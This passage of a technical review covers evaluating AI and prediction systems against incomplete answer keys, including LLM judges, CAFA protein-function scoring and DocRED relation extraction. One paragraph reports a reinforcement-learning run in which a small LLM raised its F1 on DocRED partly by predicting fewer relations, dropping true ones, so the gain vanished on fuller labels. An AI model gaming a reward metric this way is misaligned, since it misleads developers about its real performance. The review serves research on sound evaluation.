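Correct answers missing from the key therefore make up roughly a fifth of the rejected answers, and including ambiguous questions and wrong keys raises the share to about a third. If each kind of failure was equally common in every system, these failures would account for five to eight of the 24 points.

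Better matching can fix most of the remaining errors. The key for CuratedTREC, an older benchmark, uses search patterns that cover several spellings of an answer. When Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise on CuratedTREC with seven systems, manual judging raised accuracy by 9.9 points on average, and only the two versions of InstructGPT swapped places in the ranking. The questions and systems differed from those used before, so the comparison with 24 points is rough.

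### Asking questions with only one answer

If a question has only one correct answer, the key cannot omit another. OpenAI therefore built SimpleQA (2024) from short factual questions that each have a single undisputed answer. Graders still have to recognise different wordings of that answer, but they don't have to decide whether an unexpected answer might also be right. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) credit the single-answer format with making automatic grading cheap and objective. They note that much harder tests of web-searching agents, such as GAIA and BrowseComp, have mostly kept the format.

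The format excludes many ordinary questions, including those with several answers, requests for an example or an explanation, and anything whose answer changes over time. Wang and colleagues used a lighter filter, dropping only questions whose answers change or whose keys were evidently wrong, and still removed 590 of 3,610 (16%).

Gupta and colleagues are more concerned about the skills that single-answer tests leave out. Someone who wants to find every clinical mRNA vaccine trial that began in 2024 needs an agent that can combine many sources, recognise the same trial under two names and decide when to stop looking. An agent that is poor at all of this could still score well on a single-answer test because it is excellent at finding single facts.

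Another way to limit the possible answers is to ask about a particular document. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration to produce 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels, the long official documents that describe how to use a medicine. For 3,935 of them, the correct response is to decline to answer. The researchers created these questions by inserting a biomedical term into a template and checking that the term appears nowhere in the label. The closed-world assumption is reasonable here because the questions are about what the label contains, and the label is finite. It could still fail if the label mentions the same thing under another name, which a text search would miss.

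### Adding more references

Doctors often give the same patient different advice, and several of their answers may be good. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) collected medical questions with answers from several professionals and tested whether adding answers to the key makes grading more accurate. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded answers from three AI systems after receiving between zero and three expert answers per question. The table shows how well the judges' grades correlated with doctors' ratings, averaged over three correlation measures.

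| Expert answers shown | Wound care, GPT-4o | Wound care, Gemini | Dermatology, GPT-4o | Dermatology, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Every added reference improved agreement with the doctors on wound care, but on dermatology the first one helped a great deal and the others made little difference or slightly reduced agreement. Yim and colleagues suggest that the dermatology references, some of which came from an online forum, varied too much. The test sets had only 93 and 100 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even with three references, agreement with the doctors was modest.

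A second experiment comes closer to measuring the penalty for a missing answer. Yim and colleagues took one expert's answer out of the wound care key and had GPT-4o grade it against the remaining two, as if a system had written it. These answers scored 0.55 out of 1 on average, although human experts found 97.5% of each other's answers acceptable. GPT-4o gave its own answers a higher score, 0.61, while the human experts rated those lower than their colleagues' answers, at 0.86. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because it was grading its own work and its answers had three references to match instead of two. Neither advantage affects the experts' score of 0.55, which was low even though GPT-4o had two other expert answers to compare theirs with.

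### What to do with extra content

Whether an LLM judge gives credit for content that the key lacks, or takes marks off, depends partly on its instructions.

The simplest rule is to ignore anything in a response beyond the answer. When Kamalloo and colleagues judged long answers by hand, they looked only at the part that answered the question. Wang and colleagues' automatic check similarly searched the response for an entry from the key and disregarded the surrounding text. This rule avoids penalizing correct additions, but a response that surrounds one right answer with false statements is also marked correct.

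*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) penalises extra content only if it contradicts the reference answer. The benchmark gives an AI agent a dataset from a published cell biology study and asks an open question about it. The agent may well find something true that isn't in the study. The judge, GPT-4o, breaks the reference answer into separate facts, marks each one as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the agent's answer, and gives a score from 1 to 5. One question is how the expression of cytokines (signalling proteins) changes in ageing muscle. The reference answer is that IL6 rises in several cell types and IGF1 falls in fibroblasts. An agent isn't penalised for adding a claim about a third cytokine, but it is penalised for reporting a rise in IGF1.

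Under the instructions, the judge looks for contradictions only with the reference, not with biology in general, so a false claim about the third cytokine carries no penalty either. Panigrahi and colleagues guard against one way of exploiting this by requiring the judge to downgrade a correct fact to partial if it appears only in a long list of plausible genes or pathways, with no evidence from the dataset.

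A stricter rule is to penalise extra content unless a designated source supports it. The judge then needs the source as well as the key. Some judges use no key and check claims against research papers. The stricter rule suits drug labels because the label is the only authority that matters. FDARxBench measures support separately from correctness. An LLM judge compares the answer with a reference answer, while a citation score compares the passages the model cites with those used to create the question.

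That citation score can also count valid citations as wrong. A drug label opens with a summary of its main points, so the same fact can appear in two places. If the reference lists only one passage and the model cites the other, the model loses credit. The best model reached a citation F1 of only 0.53 on simple factual questions, and Xiong and colleagues report that models often cited plausible passages that were not in the reference. Some of those citations may have been valid.

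The rules treat an extra claim as follows:

| Extra claim | Ignore extras | Penalise contradictions | Penalise unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and in the source | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| True, but not in the source | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| False, on a point the reference doesn't cover | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| False, and contradicts the reference | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

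Only the strictest rule penalises false claims that the reference doesn't address, and it necessarily penalises true ones too. It therefore works best when the reference is meant to be complete, as a drug label is for questions about the label.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) include CareQA, a set of questions from Spanish healthcare exams, in *Medmarks*, their collection of 30 medical benchmarks. Their grading prompt for CareQA describes the reference to the judge as "a correct but often incomplete exam solution". The judge answers four true-or-false questions: whether the answer makes the same core claim as the reference, whether it includes the necessary details, whether it adds anything substantial, and whether it contains a serious error. They instruct the judge not to flag an addition that supplies something the question asked for and the reference left out. The judge may use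 general medical knowledge as well as the reference to identify serious errors.

Some correct answers are probably missing from the key because the questions were originally multiple-choice. The open-ended version of CareQA consists of multiple-choice questions that an LLM rephrased. In a multiple-choice exam, the keyed answer only has to be better than the other options. Without those options, other answers may be just as good.

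The four separate ratings distinguish answers that add something from answers that are wrong, which a single score would not do. But the judge must know the subject to tell a useful addition from a serious error, so the prompt makes the decision depend partly on the judge's own knowledge instead of the key.

### Judges that follow the key, and judges that overrule it

A judge that relies on the key will repeat the key's omissions. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge, showing it the question, the key and the answer. GPT-4 rejected 137 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. It accepted most of those that were worded differently from the key, but it rejected about half of the correct answers to questions with several answers. It did hardly better than exact match where the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong. By those figures, most of the 137 errors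 came from faults in the key.

More recent judges can follow a key even when it is false. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Each model marked the answers once without a solution, once with the correct solution, and once with a false solution that had, for example, a flipped sign or an error of a factor of ten.

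The error was the gap between the models' mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. When the five models' marks were averaged, the error was 13% without a solution, 8% with the correct solution and 32% with the false one. On the 652 answers that human markers had considered perfect, the false solution led individual models to deduct between 29% and 60% of the marks on average. A large group of correct answers received almost no marks. The prompt had told the models to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, so these instructions explain some of the deductions.

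Giving the models the correct solution improved their marking overall, but they also rejected a few more correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues counted the cases in which all five models gave full marks and the human markers gave zero, or the reverse. With the solution, the number of wrong answers given full marks fell from 13 to 2, while the number of correct answers given zero rose from 9 to 12, though these numbers are small. The correct answers that all the models rejected included a reasonable estimate of how many books fit in a library, and 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. A question that calls for an estimate has many acceptable answers, and a solution that gives only one of them does not show how far an answer may differ from it.

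Other judges disregard the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct entries in the keys of four question sets with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one that matched the false key and one that was correct. Their task was to grade by the key, so they should have accepted the first and rejected the second. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers as instructed with the original key, but only 49.8% when the key held an unrelated answer of the same type. GPT-5 followed the key far more consistently, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

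The judges overruled the key mainly when they were confident of the truth, and more often on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. When the false key matched the judge's own mistaken belief, the effect nearly disappeared. Changing the prompt helped only partly. Stronger instructions to follow the key reduced the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

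These results give limited support to the idea that a judge that will overrule the key would accept correct answers missing from it. A judge that rejected both answers would score exactly 50%, close to GPT-4o's 49.8%, and Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false key. The judges were better at rejecting false answers that were in the key than at accepting correct answers that were not.

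Two differences between the experiments may explain why the physics judges deferred to a false solution and many of the others did not. A model is likely to have learned the facts in SciQ during training, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool. The physics judges were also newer, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer models follow the key more closely. If so, they will grade more reliably when the key is complete, but they will also mark more correct answers wrong when the key omits them. Warner and colleagues observed the opposite in some new models, which knew enough medicine to correct poor reference answers. They describe this as both a benefit and a problem.

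Both experiments used keys with false answers, but the answers in an incomplete key may all be true. A judge can accept "Jicheng" without rejecting "Peking", so judges may handle missing answers better than these results suggest. The closest direct evidence is GPT-4's 2023 performance on the NQ-open questions with several answers.

### When the answer is a list

Gupta and colleagues designed DeepSearchQA to test exhaustive searches, which single-answer benchmarks leave out. Many of its 900 questions require a complete list, such as all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

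The grader compares the agent's list with the key, ignoring order and differences in wording, and calculates precision, recall and F1 for each question. A missing item lowers recall and an extra item lowers precision. The final score is the average F1 over all questions. The grader also labels each response fully correct, partially correct, fully incorrect, or correct with extraneous answers. The last label means the agent found everything in the key and added something else. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as hedging, in which an agent adds doubtful items to avoid missing correct ones.

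If the key is incomplete, a thorough agent can look like one that is hedging. Suppose ten items are correct but the key lists only eight. An agent that returns all ten gets 80% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 89%, and falls into the extraneous category. An agent that returns only the eight in the key gets 100% on all three measures and counts as fully correct. With a complete key, their F1 scores would be reversed.

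The "fully correct" category is especially sensitive to missing answers, because a single omission from the key rules it out for an agent that finds every correct item. If the compilers of a key had a 2% chance of missing each correct item, independently of the others, a key that should have one item would be complete 98% of the time, but a key that should have ten would be complete only 82% of the time. A perfect response could not be graded fully correct on the other 18% of ten-item questions.

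Most of Gupta and colleagues' questions name a data source or a date, so the correct list should not change. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the key. Any disagreement with the key led to a further check, and the team then corrected the key or dropped the question if it was ambiguous. This review should work well when the answer comes from one table, such as the World Bank's, because a reviewer can go through every row. It is less certain to work when the items are scattered over many websites, since the reviewers may all miss the same obscure one. Like the agents, they have difficulty telling whether an item doesn't exist or they just haven't found it.

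## Protein function prediction and undiscovered functions

In protein function prediction, many of the correct answers missing from the reference set aren't recorded anywhere, because no laboratory has done the experiments that would reveal them. This differs from question answering, where a more thorough reviewer could have found most of the missing answers.

A function prediction program takes a protein's amino acid sequence, sometimes with other data, and lists what the protein probably does. Zhapa-Camacho, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* that the public database UniProt holds more than 250 million protein sequences, and that only a few have functions confirmed by experiment.

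Researchers describe these functions with the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary of more than 50,000 terms. Its three branches cover what a protein does chemically (molecular function), which larger job it contributes to (biological process) and where in the cell it works (cellular component). An annotation is a recorded link between a protein and a term. The terms form a hierarchy, so a protein annotated with "DNA binding" also has the broader term "nucleic acid binding". Between June 2023 and January 2024, 2,236 proteins in UniProt gained 4,236 annotations, or 31,149 counting the broader terms.

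### How CAFA works

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a competition that has tested these programs about every three years since 2010. Its organisers collect the predictions, then wait for biologists to determine the proteins' functions.

Jiang, Oron and colleagues (2016) describe the second round in *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement*. In September 2013 the organisers released 100,816 protein sequences from 27 species. Teams had until January 2014 to submit their predictions, each a score between 0 and 1 for a protein paired with a GO term. Over the next eight months, laboratories published new experiments and curators entered the results in databases. In September 2014 the organisers identified 3,681 proteins that had gained experimental annotations in a branch of GO where they previously had none, and compared the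 teams' predictions with the new annotations.

The main score is F_max, the highest F1 a team reaches at any cut-off on its scores. For each cut-off, the organisers calculate precision and recall for each protein, average them over the proteins, and combine the averages into an F1. Broader terms count too, so a method that predicts "RNA binding" for a protein that binds DNA still gets credit for "nucleic acid binding".

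The delay prevents leakage, which happens when the answers to a program's test are in its training data. It also makes the test more realistic than cross-validation, in which developers hide a random part of the existing annotations and predict it from the rest. Kahanda, Funk and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches in *A close look at protein function prediction evaluation protocols*. For molecular functions in yeast, two methods had almost the same F_max under cross-validation, 0.53 and 0.54. When they trained both methods on annotations up to 2009 and tested them on proteins first annotated later, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.37. They attribute part of the drop to changes over time in which functions curators record.

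Delayed scoring works only if the annotations are new. In the third round, CAFA3, the fungus *Candida albicans* seemed to have gained many annotations, but a lot of them had been public for years in a specialist database and curators had only recently copied them into the main one. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), who report the round in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, removed these old annotations from the test.

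### Functions that nobody has tested yet

Most of the proteins that CAFA releases never enter the test, because they don't gain an experimental annotation in time. In the first round, only 866 of 50,000 (1.7%) did. The organisers leave out the rest, so predicting functions for an unstudied protein doesn't affect a team's score. But once a protein is in the test, every predicted term missing from its record counts as false, including correct terms that nobody has tested yet.

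Dessimoz, Škunca and Thomas raised this objection to CAFA in 2013, and it became known as the open-world problem. CAFA's design may make the problem worse, because many of the proteins it scores have only just received their first experimental annotation. Their records are probably shorter than those of proteins studied for decades.

Untested functions could also affect the ranking. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* (2013), an independent analysis of the first round, found that methods based on sequence similarity had a dominant effect. Such methods copy functions from known proteins with similar sequences. Biologists often use the same similarities to choose experiments, so they may confirm these predictions sooner than equally correct but less obvious ones.

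In *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction*, Friedberg and Radivojac (2016), two of CAFA's organisers, accept that missing annotations can cause correct predictions to be marked wrong, but say the impact on CAFA "has not been substantial". They argue that CAFA's metrics are robust, and that functions discovered later may be unexpected and harder to predict. If few methods predicted those functions, few correct predictions were marked wrong.

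### How scores change as annotations accumulate

Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014) worked out the effect in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, which Friedberg and Radivojac co-wrote. They asked how F1 changes when a protein gains annotations while the predictions stay the same. Suppose a method had predicted the same share of the new terms as of the old ones, and let ρ be the number of new terms divided by the number of old ones. Then:

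change in F1 = F1 × ρ × (2 × recall − F1) / (2 × recall + ρ × F1)

The recall and F1 on the right are the original values. F1 cannot exceed twice the recall, so the change is never negative. Under this assumption, missing annotations can only make a method look worse than it is.

The assumption is optimistic if later discoveries are harder to predict, so Jiang, Clark and colleagues ran simulations with 50 old and 50 new terms, drawing the number of correctly predicted new terms at random. F1 changed much less when they halved the method's expected recall on the new terms.

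For example, a protein has 40 recorded terms, and a method predicts 40, of which 20 match. Curators later add 40 more terms to the record. The table shows how the method's score depends on how many of the new terms it had predicted.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It had predicted 20 of the new terms | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| It had predicted 10 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
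| It had predicted none | 50% | 25% | 33% |

In general, F1 rises if the method had predicted more than a fraction F1/2 of the new terms, which is a quarter in this example. If it had predicted fewer, the fall in recall outweighs any rise in precision, so F1 falls.

The organisers are therefore right that F1 can be stable when new functions are hard to predict. But where the method had predicted 10 of the new terms, F1 stays at 50% only because the original record understated precision by 25 points and overstated recall by 12, and the two errors cancel. A biologist deciding which predictions to test in the laboratory cares mainly about precision, and a stable F1 is little evidence that the precision estimate is accurate.

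Some evidence suggests that later discoveries really are harder to predict. In Kahanda and colleagues' tests, all the methods did worst at predicting new annotations for proteins that already had some. But that test counted only annotations recorded after 2009 as correct, so untested functions may have lowered these scores too.

Jiang, Clark and colleagues also scored predictions against real database records, then scored them again after the databases had gained more annotations. The effect of the new annotations depended on the method, the metric and the branch of GO. They concluded that large evaluations such as CAFA were nevertheless reliable.

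### Scoring against recorded negatives

Curators can mark an annotation with "NOT" to record that a protein lacks a function. An evaluator could count a prediction as false only when it contradicts one of these annotations, and leave out predictions with no record either way. A "NOT" annotation also applies to the more specific functions below it in the hierarchy, because a protein that doesn't bind nucleic acids can't bind DNA.

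The main difficulty is that recorded negatives are rare. Zhapa-Camacho and colleagues treat function prediction as learning from only positive examples and many unlabelled ones. Suppose a method makes 100 predictions, of which 30 are recorded in the database as correct, 2 are recorded as wrong, and 68 have no record. Under CAFA's rule, the method's precision is 30%. If the evaluator uses only the 32 predictions with a record, the precision is 94%. The true figure could be from 30% to 98%. Biologists also have little reason to report that a protein lacks a function unless someone expected it to have that function, so the recorded negatives are not a random sample.

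During training, developers can account for the gaps even without negative examples. Zhapa-Camacho and colleagues' program, PU-GO, learns to rank recorded functions above unrecorded ones without having to push their scores to zero. But they still evaluate it with F_max, which counts unrecorded functions as false.

Škunca and Dessimoz used a different check for the effect of missing annotations in their study of how much data a prediction method needs. They repeated the analysis on proteins with at least five annotations, whose records should have fewer gaps, and their main conclusions held. This is a sensible test, but well-studied proteins are not typical of those biologists need predictions for.

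### Re-scoring as the database grows

The main database of GO annotations held 259,785 experimental annotations in 2011 and 434,973 in 2017. If evaluators wait longer, some predictions they had counted as false will turn out to be correct.

The fourth CAFA round allowed five years for new annotations to accumulate, longer than any other round. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 148 methods and 46,205 proteins. The rankings were stable over the years in the traditional tests, but less stable in a new test on proteins that already had annotations in the same branch of GO and then gained more. For the traditional tests, at least, the stable rankings are good evidence for the organisers' reply. They don't rule out a lasting bias, because a method that is good at predicting functions few laboratories study would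 rank too low after one year and probably still would after five.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) were concerned that CAFA's initial wait, typically four to six months, is too short for experimenters to confirm many correct predictions. In *LAFA*, they describe a server that keeps re-scoring predictions. Developers submit a finished program in a package that cannot download new data. Whenever the main database releases new annotations, about every eight weeks, the server scores the program's earlier predictions against the annotations added since. Users can compare, for example, results after four months with those after eight.

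The trial version covers three prediction programs, four simple baselines and 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. Phan and colleagues generated the predictions retrospectively. They plan to expand it to all roughly 550,000 proteins in the manually reviewed part of UniProt. They also hope to obtain newly curated annotations before they are published, so that developers of new programs could get a score immediately.

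Re-scoring requires little work because curators add the annotations anyway, but it can take years. By then a program's training data may be out of date. If nobody tests a predicted function, the prediction is scored as a false positive at every release, even if it is correct.

### Testing every gene for one function

Experimenters can avoid these unknowns by testing every gene for a single function. A gene without the function is then a real negative instead of merely untested. *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation* (2009) introduced an experimental benchmark for function prediction based on yeast mitochondria. For CAFA3, Zhou and colleagues later ran much larger screens in *Candida albicans* and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

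The team searched collections of *Candida* and *Pseudomonas* mutants, each with one gene disabled, for genes needed to form a biofilm, a layer of cells that stick together and usually cling to a surface. Normal *Candida* colonies look wrinkled on the growth medium used, so a smooth colony suggested that the disabled gene was needed. In a second test, the team checked whether *Candida* mutants left a ring of cells on plastic. To test motility, they placed *Pseudomonas* mutants on soft agar and checked after about 17 hours whether the cells had swum outwards.

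The table compares the results with the annotations that were already in the database.

| Genes | *Candida*, biofilm | *Pseudomonas*, biofilm | *Pseudomonas*, motility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in the screen, in the database | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Needed in the screen, not in the database | 240 | 532 | 403 |
| Not needed in the screen, but in the database | 29 | 25 | 12 |
| Not needed in the screen, not in the database | 2,034 | 3,491 | 3,195 |

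The database listed only 2% of the genes that the screens linked to biofilm formation and 5% of those linked to motility. A method that predicted the *Candida* results perfectly would have had a measured precision of 2% against the database.

Because they had real negatives, Zhou and colleagues could measure how well each method separated genes with a function from genes without it. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen gene with the function above a randomly chosen gene without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For biofilm formation, no method scored above 0.60 in either species, even after a follow-up competition let teams adapt their programs to these functions. The best methods did only slightly better than baselines that copy annotations from similar sequences.

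In *Pseudomonas*, a simple baseline beat every team on both functions. It used existing gene expression data to rank genes by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of other genes. CAFA had not used this baseline in its ordinary tests, so it is unclear whether it would have ranked first there too.

CAFA's ordinary results measure how well a method finds the functions of a given protein, while the screens measure how well it finds the proteins with a given function. The low scores on the screens therefore don't show that the ordinary results are too high. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the second task may be harder for broad activities such as biofilm formation. AUC is also much less sensitive than precision to missing annotations. About 11% of the *Candida* genes with no biofilm annotation were found to be needed for biofilms. If the annotated genes were typical of all the genes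 with the function, mislabelling that share of the negatives would lower an AUC of 0.80 only to about 0.77.

The screens also have errors and gaps. They found no effect for 66 of the 101 database entries they could check, often because the earlier experiments had used different conditions. One *Pseudomonas* gene, *phoB*, regulates motility only when phosphate is scarce. The *psl* genes help one strain form biofilms, but the strain in the screen uses a different carbohydrate and doesn't need them. A negative result therefore applies only to the strain and growth medium tested, and the GO term doesn't specify either. Some positive results are indirect. Mutants that cannot make the vitamin biotin probably failed the motility test because the medium didn't supply it. The screens, though called "genome-wide," were also incomplete, since the *Candida* team tested 2,746 mutants and the fungus has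 roughly 6,000 genes.

Few functions suit this kind of screen, which needs a mutant for nearly every gene and a test quick enough to repeat thousands of times. Biofilms and motility qualify because researchers can grow the mutants in bulk and judge the result by eye. To test long-term memory in fruit flies, CAFA3 had to expose the flies to wasps, which makes the females lay fewer eggs, and check whether the effect lasted into a second day. It tested only 29 genes, chosen with the help of earlier CAFA predictions, and found 12 that affected long-term memory. Several methods did well on this small set, but the rest of the fly's genes remained untested. Even for a bacterium with 4,000 genes, testing every gene for all 50,000 GO terms would take 200 million tests. Many of those terms don't apply to bacteria, but most of the ones that do have no quick test.

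## Relation extraction and facts the annotators missed

Relation extraction systems list the relations that a document states between people, places, organisations and other entities. The text contains all the evidence, whereas protein function prediction has to wait for experiments. Even so, the annotators of DocRED, one of the most widely used benchmarks, missed almost two-thirds of the relations.

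### How DocRED got its labels

*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) contains 5,053 introductions to Wikipedia articles with hand-checked labels. Each label is a triple of a subject, one of 96 relation types and an object. For example, an article on a Swedish orchestra mentions concerts at Riddarhuset in Stockholm and elsewhere calls Stockholm the capital of Sweden. A system should combine the two sentences and report that Riddarhuset's country is Sweden.

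The average document names 19.5 entities, which form about 360 ordered pairs. With 96 relation types, that makes roughly 35,000 possible triples per document. Yao and colleagues judged it infeasible to label them from scratch, so they gave the annotators a list of candidates. Looking up the entities in Wikidata, a public database closely tied to Wikipedia, produced 19.9 candidates per document, and extraction models added another 7.8. The annotators kept 57% of the Wikidata candidates and 48% of the models'. They were also instructed to add any relations missing from the list.

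A relation that neither source proposed could therefore still enter the reference set, but this rarely happened. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts relabel 96 of the documents by checking every pair of entities, without being given candidates. Combined with DocRED's own labels, which the researchers assumed to be correct, the experts' labels gave 3,308 relations, of which DocRED had listed 1,214. The candidates had missed 2,141 of the 3,308, and the original annotators had added only 47 of those.

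Huang and colleagues blame the annotation procedure for the omissions. An annotator can confirm a candidate relation by checking one pair of entities, but has to check hundreds of pairs to find an omission, and the candidates were supposed to save that work. The annotators mostly added relations that were easy to spot. Both entities appeared in the same sentence in 45% of their additions, compared with about 20% of all the omissions.

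The omissions also followed Wikidata's gaps, which are larger for obscure subjects. For the article on the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions all four shows in similar ways.

Complete labelling took the experts about half an hour per document. At that rate, one person would need about 2,500 hours to label all of DocRED, and double-checking everything would take twice as long.

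### Better test labels and better training labels

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, chose a less laborious repair. They again had people check candidate relations, this time in 4,053 of the documents and with candidates from newer extraction models. In the revised dataset, Re-DocRED, the number of relations per document rose from 12.3 to 34.7 in the 1,000 development documents and from 12.5 to 28.1 in the 3,053 training documents.

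Researchers use the new labels both to test models and to train them, and each use affects scores. The scores of a model trained only on the old labels show the effect on testing alone. On DocRED, the model had a precision of 65%, a recall of 64% and an F1 of 64%. On Re-DocRED's test set, which is half of the same 1,000 documents, its precision was 92%, its recall 32% and its F1 48%, so DocRED had greatly understated its precision and overstated its recall.

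The formulas for an incomplete reference set account for both changes. Dividing 65% by 92% gives a coverage of 71%, the share of the model's correct answers that DocRED listed. DocRED listed only 35% of all the relations now known (12.3 of 34.7). Because 71% is about twice 35%, measured recall should be about twice the true recall of 32%, and it was.

Huang and colleagues compared five models on exactly the same 96 documents. In this table, coverage is the first precision divided by the second.

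| Model | Precision, DocRED | Precision, relabelled | F1, DocRED | F1, relabelled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 33.9% | 75% |
| GAIN | 60.0% | 81.1% | 58.3% | 41.8% | 74% |
| SSAN | 63.1% | 84.5% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 75% |
| ATLOP | 66.3% | 90.3% | 62.5% | 44.5% | 73% |
| DocuNet | 66.9% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 44.1% | 75% |

Coverage was nearly the same for all five models, probably because they had learned from the same incomplete labels and so tended to find the same relations. The ranking therefore changed little. DocuNet dropped from first place to third, but only 0.4 points separate the top three on the new labels, which is too small a difference to rank them reliably on 96 documents.

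The effect on training is larger. Developers usually treat every unlabelled pair as an example of "no relation", so a model trained on DocRED learns not to report many true relations. When Tan and colleagues trained on Re-DocRED instead, F1 on the new test set rose from 48% to 78%. The 14-point difference between the old benchmark's 64% and the new one's 78% combines a 16-point fall from the new test labels with a 30-point rise from the new training labels.

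The rise comes mainly from recall. *Semi-automatic Data Enhancement for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision* (Li, Jia and Zheng, 2023) tested another model on a further extension of Re-DocRED's test set. The model's recall was 32% after training on DocRED and 64% after training on Re-DocRED, while its precision was about 85% both times.

Incomplete labels can also distort reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model towards higher scores. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, trained a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based mostly on F1 against DocRED's labels. F1 on DocRED rose by 2.5 points, partly because the model predicted 18% fewer relations. But about a fifth of the predictions it dropped were true according to Re-DocRED, and the gain disappeared on Re-DocRED's labels.

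### The same LLM answers under both sets of labels

Facts missing from the labels affect the ranking more when the systems differ in which answers they leave out. Sun tried eight prompting methods with GPT-5.2 on 998 DocRED documents and scored the same answers against both sets of labels. The table shows F1 for four of the methods.

| Method | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 32.9% | 27.2% |
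| Reflexion | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| Single pass | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Rule feedback | 29.4% | 29.6% |

In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the LLM criticises and revises its own answers. In the rule feedback method, a program checks the answers against ten logical rules (for example, if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse) and gives the LLM feedback on which relation seems to be missing. This method came fifth of eight on DocRED and first on Re-DocRED.

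Self-Refine deleted 6,942 of the LLM's first answers. Only 14% of them were correct by DocRED's labels, so the deletions raised the score. By Re-DocRED's labels, 31% were correct, and the deletions lowered the score. DocRED's labels instead put the rule feedback method at a disadvantage. Of the 364 relations it added on the program's suggestion, 14% were correct by DocRED's labels and 43% by Re-DocRED's.

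Missing labels don't explain all of Self-Refine's lead on DocRED, because nearly half of its gain from revising came from fixing entity names that the grader could not resolve. On Re-DocRED, the rule feedback method's one-point lead over a single pass was not statistically significant by Sun's threshold, but its lead over Self-Refine and Reflexion was clearer.

If Re-DocRED's compilers had used similar rules to find missing relations, the new labels would have favoured the rule feedback method. Sun checked, and the ten rules could derive only 6.8% of the relations added to these documents.

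Sun also proposes auditing a reference set before testing any system, by counting the relations that the rules imply but the set lacks. The audit found 1.71 per 100 listed relations in DocRED and 0.26 in Re-DocRED. It needs no new annotation and correctly shows that DocRED is less complete, but it greatly undercounts the omissions. DocRED lacks almost two relations for every one it lists, and most of the missing relations don't follow from any of the rules.

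### Why ranking scores level off

Knowledge graphs have the same gaps. Evaluators usually test a system by how it ranks all the entities in the graph for each query. They often report both the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank over the listed answers, and Hits@K, the share of listed answers that rank in the top *K*. When evaluators calculate a listed answer's rank, they leave out the other listed answers, but any unlisted correct answer ranked above it still pushes it down.

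A stronger model identifies more of the listed answers, which raises its score. But it also identifies more of the correct answers missing from the list and ranks them near the top, which lowers its score and largely cancels the gain.

Suppose a query has 12 correct answers and the graph lists six of them. A weak model puts three listed and three unlisted answers at the top, in random order. The other six correct answers rank so low that they score almost nothing. Each listed answer in the top group is ranked against the three unlisted ones, so it is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. Its expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52. Only half of the listed answers are in the top group, so the model's expected MRR is 0.26.

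A perfect model recognises all 12 answers. Each listed answer is now ranked against six unlisted ones and is equally likely to take any rank from first to seventh, so the expected MRR is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7)/7 = 0.37.

| Metric | Recognises half | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|
| MRR, complete list | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MRR, half the answers missing | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Hits@1, half missing | 0.13 | 0.14 |
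| Hits@3, half missing | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hits@10, half missing | 0.50 | 1.00 |

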